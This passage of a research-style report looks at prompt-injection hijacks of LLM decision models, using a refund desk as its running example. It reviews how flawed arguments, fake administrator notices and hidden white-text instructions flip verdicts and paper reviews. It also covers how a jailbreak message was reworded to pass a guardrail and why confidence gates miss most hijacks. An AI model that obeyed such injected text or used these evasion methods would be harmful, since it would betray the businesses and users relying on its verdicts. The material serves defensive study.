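A loss above zero means the verdict is wrong. The search kept the best edit so far and stopped once the answer was wrong by a clear margin or it had used its budget of 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the method. The whole search used just over a million queries.

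An edit can also change the correct answer, for example by adding a genuine new fact that makes a different verdict right. Language models therefore reviewed the edits. Any edit that had fooled a model got a stricter second check, in which a model from another company had to confirm each removal. The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 edited questions. One method adds options that closely resemble the right one but are meant to be wrong. Without the review, this method would have appeared to succeed 38.4% of the time instead of 8.3%, mostly because the new options were also correct.

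Hu and colleagues counted an attack only if Jev had reliably answered the original question correctly and then answered the edited version incorrectly in at least two of three fresh calls. They also repeated the unchanged questions to see how often Jev went wrong by chance. It did so in 4 of 2,388 calls, a noise floor of 0.17%.

| What the attacker changes | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Adds a command to replace the task and return a chosen answer | 92.0% |
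| Adds a notice that claims to come from an administrator | 86.1% |
| Adds a plausible but invalid argument | 77.2% |
| Reorders the evidence (only 25 questions) | 72.0% |
| Adds irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Adds another person's opinion or wish | 57.5% |
| Alters characters within words | 24.1% |
| Adds a command to the definition of a wrong option | 21.1% |
| Substitutes synonyms | 9.1% |
| Adds wrong options that resemble the right one | 8.3% |
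| Paraphrases a sentence | 8.0% |
| Reorders the options | 2.4% |
| All methods | 46.3% |

Jev is fairly stable when only the wording or layout changes, but much less so when someone adds an argument for the wrong answer. In one example, a bank customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can create in a day, and Jev has to say what a direct answer must provide. The correct option is *limit*. The attacker appended an argument that the number of cards depends on the money available, so the direct answer is the account balance. Jev then chose *balance* with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97.

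The result for flawed arguments is the most worrying for a refund desk because such arguments need not contain a command. Hu and colleagues searched the inserted arguments for typical command phrases and found them in only 17 of 536. The other 519 still flipped 77.6% of verdicts. The customer with the day-34 claim could argue that a 30-day period means working days, of which only about 24 have passed. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch this argument, and honest customers write similar things.

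There are two reasons to treat the exact percentages with some caution. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently over ten runs, although three language-model agents working without access to it nearly always agreed. The review of the edits is less dependable. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 52 successful attacks individually and agreed with the first review on 75% of them, so some of the counted flips may be reasonable responses to a changed question. Counting every edit that the review removed as a failed attack lowers the overall rate from 46.3% to 32.3%, still far above the noise floor.

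Other models share Jev's weakness. The team sent the edits they had found against Jev to eight open models without further search and flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of each model's correct verdicts. Flawed arguments were the most effective method on five of the eight. The two lowest rates belonged to models that compare numerical representations of the text and the options, but these models answered only about half of the original questions correctly. Reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. Two models that differed only in that training stage both had a flip rate of 45.7% on the questions they shared.

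Hu and colleagues also tried an attack on working software, the open-source program Agentgateway, which passes messages between users and language models. Its Jev guardrail rates each message from 0 to 3 for attempts to make a model abandon its rules, and the program rejects anything rated 2 or more. One well-known message of this kind scored 2.5. When the team added an argument that it was only a request for a particular answer format, the message scored below 1.9 and got through in all three trials, with its rule-breaking instructions intact. The result covers only one message, and the team tested several edited versions to find one that worked.

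### A much lower success rate on tool choices

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested the same version of Jev and got a far more reassuring result. They adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents that combines 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In each case, Jev received the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest result from a tool, part of which the attacker had written. It then chose whether to give the user a final answer, call the same tool again or call the tool the attacker wanted.

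The original attacks made Jev choose the attacker's tool in 9 of 510 cases, or 1.8%. With eight available actions instead of three, they succeeded in 8 cases. Adding the common instruction to disregard earlier instructions reduced the number of successes to zero. Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities and 24 more attempts per case. The highest probability found for the attacker's tool rose on average from 0.043 to 0.084, but successes rose only to 18 cases, or 3.5%. An attack counted as a success here if at least three of five fresh calls selected the attacker's tool.

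The two teams define success differently, but this explains little of the gap. Hu and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, while Wu and Lim count only the attacker's chosen action. Even when Wu and Lim counted every change of action, the original attacks changed only 3.3% of decisions.

The tool-choice cases and the virtual-card example differ more in their wrong answers. In the tool-choice cases, the attacker's action usually has nothing to do with what the user asked for, and comparing it with the request shows this. In the virtual-card example, the wrong option is a possible reply to the same question, and the attacker only has to link the two. Wu and Lim's results fit this explanation. Of their 18 final successes, 14 had the same goal, dispatching emergency services, perhaps because sending help can look reasonable whatever the user's original task was.

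The attackers also searched differently. Wu and Lim's program chose from 72 fixed combinations of opening, ending and number of repetitions around the same request, while the attacking model in *JevAdvBench* could write a new argument for every question. On a sample of 465 attacks, that model's first proposal flipped 13.1% of verdicts and the full search flipped 43.2%. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) also found that optimisation had a large effect in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, where they attacked two small models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Handwritten commands changed about 5% of verdicts, while text optimised against the model by an algorithm changed 31% to 32%. Random text of the same length changed less than 2%.

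But search cannot be the whole explanation, because even the first proposals in *JevAdvBench* succeeded about seven times as often as the original attacks in Wu and Lim's study. The first proposals that planted commands succeeded about a quarter of the time.

Wu and Lim identify two further factors. The first is the initial margin, which is the probability of the safe action minus that of the attacker's action before the search begins. If a refund model gives *refuse* a probability of 0.50 and *approve* 0.44, the margin is 0.06, and moving just over 0.03 from *refuse* to *approve* changes the verdict. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.01, the attacker has to move more than 0.48. The second factor is the attacker's share of the input. The table shows how many attacks succeeded after the search.

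| Initial margin | Attacker's text inside a longer tool result | Tool result mostly attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because Wu and Lim measured the margin with the original attack already in place, so the row includes cases where that attack had already worked. They also chose these groups after seeing the results, and the successes come from very few goals and tasks. The second row is more informative. Attackers who wrote most of the input sometimes overcame a wide margin, while those who wrote only part of it almost never did. *JevAdvBench* does not report the attacker's share, but the virtual-card question is a single sentence, and its inserted arguments and commands were 30 to 180 words long.

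No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Still, they help a developer judge which result is more relevant. An agent that chooses tools for a clearly stated task, with a few untrusted lines in a long document, resembles Wu and Lim's cases. The refund desk is closer to *JevAdvBench* because the customer writes the whole claim, *approve* is always a believable answer, and the customers with most reason to cheat are often those just outside the rules, where the margin may be small.

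### Scores for scientific papers

General language models are at risk as well as typed decision models. Some researchers have tried to manipulate those used for peer review by hiding instructions in their papers in white text on a white background. Readers can't see the text, but software that extracts text from the PDF includes it.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether this works on 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Ten models filled in a schema based on the conference's review form, with fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and several scores. The overall rating could be 1, 3 or 5 for rejection and 6, 8 or 10 for acceptance. Keuper placed a short passage before each paper, either praising the paper and asking for high scores or criticising it and asking for low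 ones. The table gives the share of papers rated 6 or higher by each of seven models. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

| Model | No added text | Praise | Criticism | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
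| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

GPT-5-mini gives the clearest evidence that added praise worked. Several other models accepted nearly every paper without it, so praise could hardly raise their acceptance rates. For those models, the drop to zero after added criticism better shows how much control the added text had. The paper summaries changed little, so a person who read only the summary in a manipulated review might notice nothing wrong.

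The last three models seem to resist the attack, but more than half of their ratings were invalid, most often a 4. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may also be easier to manipulate. The schema could also be part of the reason, because it defined the rating as any whole number. Only the prompt listed the six valid values, so enforcing the schema would not have blocked a 4. A closed list would have forced these models to choose a valid rating, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would then have followed the injected text.

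Later work confirms that such attacks can succeed, but their effect varies widely between models. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models, using 200 papers for the open models and 50 for the commercial ones. Each model scored papers on seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total of 21 out of 35 meant at least a weak acceptance. The most effective attacks raised Mistral Small's scores by almost 14 points, enough to turn a clear rejection with 8 points into a weak acceptance. Across the open models, attacks changed up to 86% of decisions. Qwen3 30B's scores never rose by more than about 2.3 points on average, and GPT-5's hardly changed.

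GPT-5-mini accepted every paper after Keuper's praise, but the attacks that Sahoo and colleagues single out as effective against it raised its scores by less than two points. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Keuper put the text before the paper and asked for one overall rating, while Sahoo and colleagues put it at the end of the last page and added up seven scores. Sahoo and colleagues' results also differ from those of *JevAdvBench* on how well it works to cite other people's opinions. In their tests, claims that experts or many other readers approved of the paper sometimes lowered its score, by about 4 points on two of the open models.

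ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). The threat of punishment may deter authors, who submit under their own names, more than it deters an anonymous customer with a new email address.

A small average change in scores is weak evidence that a review system is safe. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on 50 rejected papers with added manipulations. One system's own scores barely changed, but it scored almost every paper between 4 and 6 anyway. Another had the smallest average change, yet the changes for individual papers had a standard deviation of 2.46 points when a separate model did the scoring.

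## Measuring, correcting and capping confidence

Jev reported a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97 when it chose the wrong option for the virtual-card question. Before the refund shop acts on such numbers, it needs to know how often verdicts at each confidence level are right, which depends partly on where the number comes from.

In the refund schema, the model writes its stated confidence after the verdict, and that number may not match the label probability. The label probability is how likely the model was to write *approve* at that point, not how likely *approve* is to be right. Putting the reasoning first can widen this difference, because once the model has written that the claim is in time, *approve* will often have a probability close to 1, even if the model miscounted the days.

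### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose the shop has checked 20 past verdicts by hand.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.000 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.200 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the verdicts into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with larger bands counting for more:

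ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of verdicts in a band and N is the total. The table gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.125. The Brier score instead compares each verdict's confidence p with its outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (p − y)²

A correct verdict at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sum is 4.125, so the score is 4.125 / 20 = 0.206. Lower is better on both measures.

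A low calibration error doesn't make confidence scores useful. Since 14 of the 20 verdicts were right, a model that always reported 0.70 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the shop find doubtful claims. Its Brier score would be 0.210, slightly worse than 0.206, because the Brier score also depends on whether right verdicts get more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures only how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

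### Stated confidence in current models

Early results were mixed. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence percentages chat models wrote could be better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, though still too high. Xiong and colleagues found the same year that models were often overconfident, but that more capable models tended to be less so.

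Recent models use few of the values on the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. The values still helped separate right from wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. Every model did this somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20, so the refund shop could try that scale in its schema.

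Overconfidence varies widely between models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, and required a JSON record with an answer, a confidence and a list of evidence files. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or above, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range, averaging 94.5, and 95% of those were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller.

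The questions and the prompt also matter. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first with 0.103. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most overconfident models in Dai and Wang's test. One possible reason is that the *ConfidenceBench* prompt defined 25 as a guess, whereas Dai and Wang defined only the two ends of the scale.

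A small model's confidence field may be close to worthless. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models output a confidence of 95% or more in over 87% of their readable responses. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the model's probability was spread over several answers, but it still output a high confidence.

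A model's internal activity may contain better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that simple classifiers trained on small models' internal activity could partly tell right answers from wrong ones on questions where stated confidence did so at a near-chance level. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of internal components that raise it whether or not the answer is right.

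Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented as either the model's own or the user's. Stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The shop could therefore ask for the confidence in a second call that presents the verdict as someone else's. This requires an extra call, which will also contain any text injected into the claim.

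Studies of how reasoning affects calibration appear to conflict, but their tests differ. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same base models and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 6 points overconfident to 21 on climate statements as its reasoning budget grew. That test compared the model's ratings with the confidence levels human experts had assigned to the statements, which is a different task from judging its own answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models surer of wrong answers, but that analysis covered only questions the models always got wrong, where any rise in confidence counts as an error. In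 *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at the highest. Some reasoning probably helps the shop's refund classifier, but calibration may not keep improving with more of it.

### Label probabilities

Reading the probability from the output distribution avoids the model's tendency to write round numbers, but training a language model to be a chat assistant distorts these probabilities too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average ECE on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 0.06 before that training to 0.22 after it. The same chat models had an even higher ECE, between 0.41 and 0.71, when asked for a percentage for each of the four answers in turn.

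Typed decision models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested them on decisions that agents have to make. Jev had an ECE of 0.068. Gemma, a general model, gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.98 but was right only 79% of the time, for an ECE of 0.191. OpenAI's Decisions API was underconfident, with an average probability of about 0.66 and an accuracy of at least 70%. Underconfidence does no harm by itself, but a shop that acts only on verdicts above a fixed confidence threshold will send many correct ones to its staff.

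### Correcting the number

If the shop has labelled verdicts, it can correct either kind of number. Temperature scaling applies the sampling-temperature formula to the options' probabilities, with T fitted to past verdicts. The shop chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct option. Suppose the best value is T = 2 and the model gives *approve* 0.94, *refuse* 0.05 and *refer* 0.01. Raising these to the power 1/2 gives 0.970, 0.224 and 0.100, and dividing by their sum gives 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The verdict is still *approve*, but its confidence has fallen from 0.94 to 0.75. Some software, such as the open-source library Ludwig, automatically learns a temperature and applies it to every later prediction.

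Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it needs few examples but cannot correct an irregular pattern of miscalibration. It also cannot lower a probability of exactly 1, which the shop may receive if the provider rounds.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near that level, but never gives a higher original confidence a lower corrected one. In the table, verdicts at 0.80 were right less often than those at 0.60, so the method pools the two groups. Five of those ten verdicts were right, so both levels become 0.50. The 0.95 level becomes 0.90. The Brier score falls from 0.206 to 0.170 and the ECE to zero. These results are optimistic because they come from the same 20 verdicts used to fit the correction. The shop should fit the correction on a few hundred verdicts and measure it on others. If a model writes 95 for almost everything,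 isotonic regression can only replace 95 with the model's overall accuracy.

TypeSafe trained its model for calibration from the start. Almeida calls the method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and contrasts its goal, honest probabilities, with the answers people prefer, which are the goal of much chat training. A reward based on the Brier score shows how such training can work. If a verdict is right with probability q and the model reports p, the expected score is

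q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected loss is lowest when p = q, so a model can't reduce its average loss by overstating or understating its confidence. This holds only for the mixture of inputs used in training.

### Other tasks and other languages

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show how much calibration can vary with the kind of input. Jev's ECE was 0.034 when it judged whether messages to a chatbot were harmful and 0.290 when it judged whether scientific papers were relevant to a query. It still scored a relevant paper above an irrelevant one 92% of the time, so a correction fitted to that task could remove much of the calibration error. On records of agents' actions, Jev's ECE was much lower, at 0.076, but it scored an unsafe record above a safe one only 77% of the time, and rescaling the scores cannot fix that poor ranking.

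Further training can improve a model's ranking while worsening its calibration. Messoudi and Mansar trained a small open decision model for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples from their tasks. On questions about whether a programming post was relevant, its ranking improved from 60% to 81%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.051 to 0.160.

A model's confidence can also depend on the language of the request. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, took 1,000 requests of the kind people make to voice assistants and sent each one in 51 languages to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models had to choose the purpose of each request from 59 options. OpenAI's model correctly identified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave the right option probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively.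 A program that acts only at 0.9 or above would handle the English request and send the other two to a person.

Among requests that a model classified correctly both in English and in another language, the English version reached the 0.9 confidence threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average depending on the model. At most 8.2% of the classifications above the threshold were wrong in any language, so the main disadvantage for speakers of other languages was delay. But on a different task, judging how two sentences relate, the error rate above the threshold reached 29% in Urdu.

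An ordinary calibration check can miss this gap. For OpenAI's model, the ECE in each language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, but the share of requests above the threshold was up to 32 points lower. A model that is less accurate in Swahili should also be less confident in Swahili, so it can be well calibrated and still reach the threshold less often. Lower accuracy does not explain the whole gap, because English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points when Yao and colleagues adjusted the figures as if 75% of answers were right in every language. The gap also appeared when the English versions were the translations, so translation is not its only cause. For requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, the English translations reached the threshold 25 to 33 points more often than the originals.

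Translating the requests into English first reduced the main gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Translating the question and definitions into the customer's language did not close the gap, and on OpenAI's model it grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. For a refund desk, translating the claims into English is more promising, although it adds another model that an attacker's text can reach.

### Attacks on stated confidence

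Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to change the confidence that models state. One of their programs found the words in a question that most affected a model's confidence and replaced them with synonyms, keeping changes that lowered the confidence but roughly preserved the meaning. They ran it mainly on GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. On average, it lowered the confidence for 29% of questions, by 18.5 points where it worked, and changed 22% of the answers that had been right. A cruder program that replaced, swapped and deleted words at random affected 42.5% of questions and changed 42% of right answers, though deleting words may sometimes have changed the question's meaning.

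They also used a search algorithm to find strings of words that lowered confidence across many questions when added to the system message. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made the problem worse.

Both models are old, and a dishonest customer usually wants the opposite result, high confidence in *approve*. Lower confidence would mainly help someone who wanted to overload the shop's staff with referrals. Still, the study shows that irrelevant wording can change a model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that suppressing certain phrases in the models' own reasoning also changed their confidence. Added text can also produce high confidence in a false verdict, as the virtual-card argument did.

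### What a cap changes

A confidence cap is the simplest limit because it needs no labelled data. With a cap of 0.95, code lowers any higher confidence, such as 0.96 or 0.999, to 0.95. If a yes-or-no verdict at 0.999 is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of 0.001, so the log loss is −ln 0.001 = 6.9. The cap raises that probability to 0.05 and reduces the loss to 3.0. It also raises the loss on a correct verdict from 0.001 to 0.051, so it lowers the average loss only if more than about 1.3% of the verdicts at 0.999 are wrong.

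GPT-5.6-sol's answers in Sánchez's test would easily meet that condition. If it had stated a confidence of 0.985 every time and been right 83% of the time, the average log loss on whether its answers were right would be about 0.73. A cap of 0.95 would reduce this to 0.55, and a cap of 0.83, equal to the accuracy, would reduce it to 0.46. But all the answers would still have the same confidence, so the cap would not help the shop tell which 17% were wrong.

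A cap does even less for a confidence gate, which acts on verdicts at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. With original confidence p, cap c and threshold t, a verdict passes if

min(p, c) ≥ t

A verdict passes the gate exactly when both its original confidence p and the cap c are at least the threshold t. With a cap of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.90, the gate passes the same verdicts as it would without the cap, including a hijacked verdict with confidence 0.999. With the same cap and a threshold of 0.97, it passes none. If the code requires confidence strictly above the threshold, setting the threshold equal to the cap also blocks every verdict.

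A cap can change decisions when the program uses confidence in a calculation. Suppose the shop pays automatically only if the refund multiplied by the chance of error is at most £20. At a confidence of 0.999, this rule allows refunds of up to £20,000. Capping confidence at 0.95 lowers the limit to £400. This is a sensible protection, but it only restricts the amount, and a false verdict on a £300 claim passes as easily as a true one. The shop could set the same £400 limit without asking the model for a confidence score.

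The cap belongs in ordinary code, after the program has stored the original value. Verdicts at 0.96 and 0.999 become indistinguishable once capped, and the shop may later want to compare them. Putting the cap in the schema is riskier, for the same reason as limiting the days field to 30. A model about to write 99 may write 95, 90 or even 9 instead.

### Limits that depend on evidence

A conditional limit can add information because it depends on something that code has checked. The shop might cap confidence at 0.7 unless code finds a passage from the quotes field word for word in the claim. With a threshold of 0.75, a verdict without a matching quotation then goes to a person, however high its original confidence. The cap doesn't change which verdicts go to a person if the threshold is 0.7 or lower.

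This stops a model from relying on a sentence it invented. But a one-word quotation will match almost any claim, and a quotation in which the model has corrected the customer's spelling will fail an exact match. The shop should require a minimum length and ignore differences in spacing and punctuation. Even then, the rule shows only that the quoted words are in the claim. On the day-34 claim, the model can copy both dates correctly, miscount the days between them and still pass.

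An attacker can satisfy the rule by writing the passage that the model quotes. In the hijacked version of that claim, the model quotes the sentence about the supervisor, the code finds it, and the limit no longer applies. An honest customer who describes the fault vaguely may be worse off, because the model has nothing suitable to quote.

Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model supplies, from a receipt, which a third party can check against a fixed file. For the refund desk, this must be a file the customer cannot write to. The shop could allow confidence above 0.7 only if its order record confirms the purchase date and its staff log confirms any approval the claim mentions. A claim of approval from the invented supervisor would fail this check.

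It also matters whether a model's confidence can override an evidence check. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in software and uses a decision model to review its findings. The model can lower a finding's confidence or flag it for review, but it cannot restore a finding that failed an evidence check. Under the same rule, the refund shop could send a low-confidence claim to a person even when the records match, but it could not release a payment that the records contradict, however high the model's confidence.

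## Sending uncertain verdicts to a person

Some refund claims depend on facts that no record can confirm, such as whether a kettle leaked. For these claims, the shop can use a confidence gate, which sends a claim to staff when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) traces this idea to a rule for abstaining that Chow published in 1970. The shop has to choose a threshold that sends staff no more claims than they can handle.

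### Setting the threshold

A round confidence threshold such as 0.8 has different effects on different models. *Beveridge* (2026) presents a family of decision models and reports how many of their answers reach that level. On one test, a model gave only 14.0% of its answers a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 97.1% of those were right. On support requests, which were outside its training, another model gave 98.8% of its answers at least 0.8, and 88.3% of those were right. The shop's staff would have to read most of the claims with the first model and almost none with the second, although more than one in ten of the second model's automatic verdicts would be wrong.

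A better starting point is the number of honest claims that the staff have time to read. The shop collects past claims without injected text, runs the classifier on each one and records a score, which is one minus the top label probability. A high score means low confidence. The shop then chooses a false alarm rate α, the share of such claims it is willing to send to a person. In their study of hijacks, Yao and colleagues set the threshold at the k-th smallest of the n scores, where

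k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 100 claims and a false alarm rate of 5%, this is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If that score is 0.30, the gate sends every claim with a top probability below 0.70 to a person.

The formula uses n + 1 to include the next claim. If that claim comes from the same stream as the first 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Only the last five places raise an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, just under 5%. This is an average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, so the gate from any one sample can be noticeably stricter or looser. The formula also requires a sample of at least 19 claims for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and at least 99 for a rate of 1%.

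Staff should read the sample before the shop uses it, because hijacked claims with low confidence would raise the threshold score and let more hijacks through later. Finally, the shop tests the gate on claims that weren't used to set it. Honest claims give the actual false alarm rate, and copies of them with attack text added give the missed share, which is the share of hijacks that pass without an alarm.

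### Two notes and five systems

Yao and colleagues followed this procedure with three language models (Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash, and GPT-6 Luna called through OpenAI's Decisions API) and two decision models (Microsoft's and version 1.14 of Jev). The models sorted news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each task had two runs with different texts. The first news run used 100 articles to set the threshold and 200 to test it, and the larger run used 500 to set it and 400 to test it. One film-review run used 100 sentences to set the threshold and the other used 300, and each used 200 to test it.

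For each article, the team picked one of the wrong categories at random as the attacker's target and added a note at the end. In the plain note, the attacker claims that editors have already verified that the article belongs to the target category. The certain note adds one sentence describing that label as certain, with a request that the model give it all the probability. An attacker can write either note without querying a model or knowing the threshold. The team left out articles that the model already put in the target category.

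In a separate test with 200 articles and 15 injected texts, low confidence initially looked like a good warning sign of a hijack. The AUROC, here the chance that a hijack has lower confidence than a verdict on an unaltered article, was 0.92 or 0.93 on all five systems.

The gate itself did much worse. The table gives the results of the larger news run, where the threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate. The actual rate was between 4.2% and 5.5%.

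| | Plain note: hijacked | missed by the gate | Certain note: hijacked | missed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft's model | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

Across both news runs, the gate missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by the plain note on the three language models, and 95% to 100% of those caused by the certain note. The extra sentence in the certain note helped the attacker by causing far more hijacks and by making the gate miss a larger share of them.

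The language models gave similar results on the film reviews. In both runs, the gate missed 98% to 100% of the hijacks caused by the certain note. It missed 26% to 92% of those caused by the plain note, depending on the model and the run.

The decision models were harder to hijack with these notes, but the gate was not the main reason they did better. On news, the gate missed 77% and 94% of the certain note's hijacks of Microsoft's model in the two runs. For Jev, it missed 59% and 90%, though the 90% is based on only 20 hijacks. On film reviews, the gate caught more, missing between 8% and 59% across the two models. In the run with the 8% miss rate, it also sent 12% of the unaltered reviews to a person, more than twice the target. Jev was also much easier to hijack on film reviews than on news, and the plain note changed 43% to 44% of the film review verdicts the team attacked.

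The decision models resisted less when the attacker could query them. For each system, a program tried 32 to 50 combinations of handwritten phrases on 20 articles and kept the one that gave the attacker's category the highest average probability. On 110 other articles, this text hijacked 95% of the eligible verdicts from Microsoft's model and 78% of Jev's. The hijacked verdict also passed the gate on 83% of the articles for Microsoft's model and 45% for Jev's. For the language models, this figure was 98% to 100%.

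### Why a good ranking can stop so few hijacks

The AUROC can be 0.92 even when the gate misses more than half of the hijacks, because most verdicts on ordinary texts are close to certain. Suppose that 92 of 100 honest refund claims get a top probability of at least 0.98, the other eight get between 0.50 and 0.70, and every hijack gets 0.73. A hijack then has lower confidence than 92% of the honest claims, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a false alarm rate of 5% puts the gate's threshold among the eight doubtful claims, at perhaps 0.62, so every hijack passes.

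The real numbers were close to this example. In the first news run, the language models' thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72, and the median top probability of the plain note's hijacks was between 0.68 and 0.79. The certain note raised that median to between 0.96 and 0.99. Even those hijacks ranked somewhat below the usual verdict, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78 over the two runs, but their top probabilities were far above any threshold that would limit how many verdicts the staff must review.

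AUROC averages the share of hijacks caught over every false alarm rate, including rates of 30% or 50%, at which no shop could hire enough people to check the alarms. The same problem affects models that look for attacks directly. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether each of 47,611 texts contained a prompt injection. Jev's AUROC was 0.871, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 12.5% of the attacks. GPT-5.5 had a higher AUROC, 0.897, but caught only 8.4% at the same false alarm rate.

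A shop could accept more false alarms to catch more hijacks. When Yao and colleagues doubled the false-alarm target to 10% in the larger news run, the share of hijacks missed on the language models fell to between 22% and 35% for the plain note but was still 86% to 100% for the certain note. At a 1% target, the gate missed at least 84% of the plain note's hijacks and nearly all of the certain note's.

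Changing the confidence formula did not help much either. Gates that used the gap between the two highest probabilities, or the entropy of the whole distribution, still missed 93% to 100% of the certain note's hijacks on the language models. The attacker also does not have to mention probability. In the first news run, adding to the plain note that the label was certain raised the share of hijacks missed from 54–73% to 67–91%. A version that called the label certain and all other categories incorrect raised it to 99–100%.

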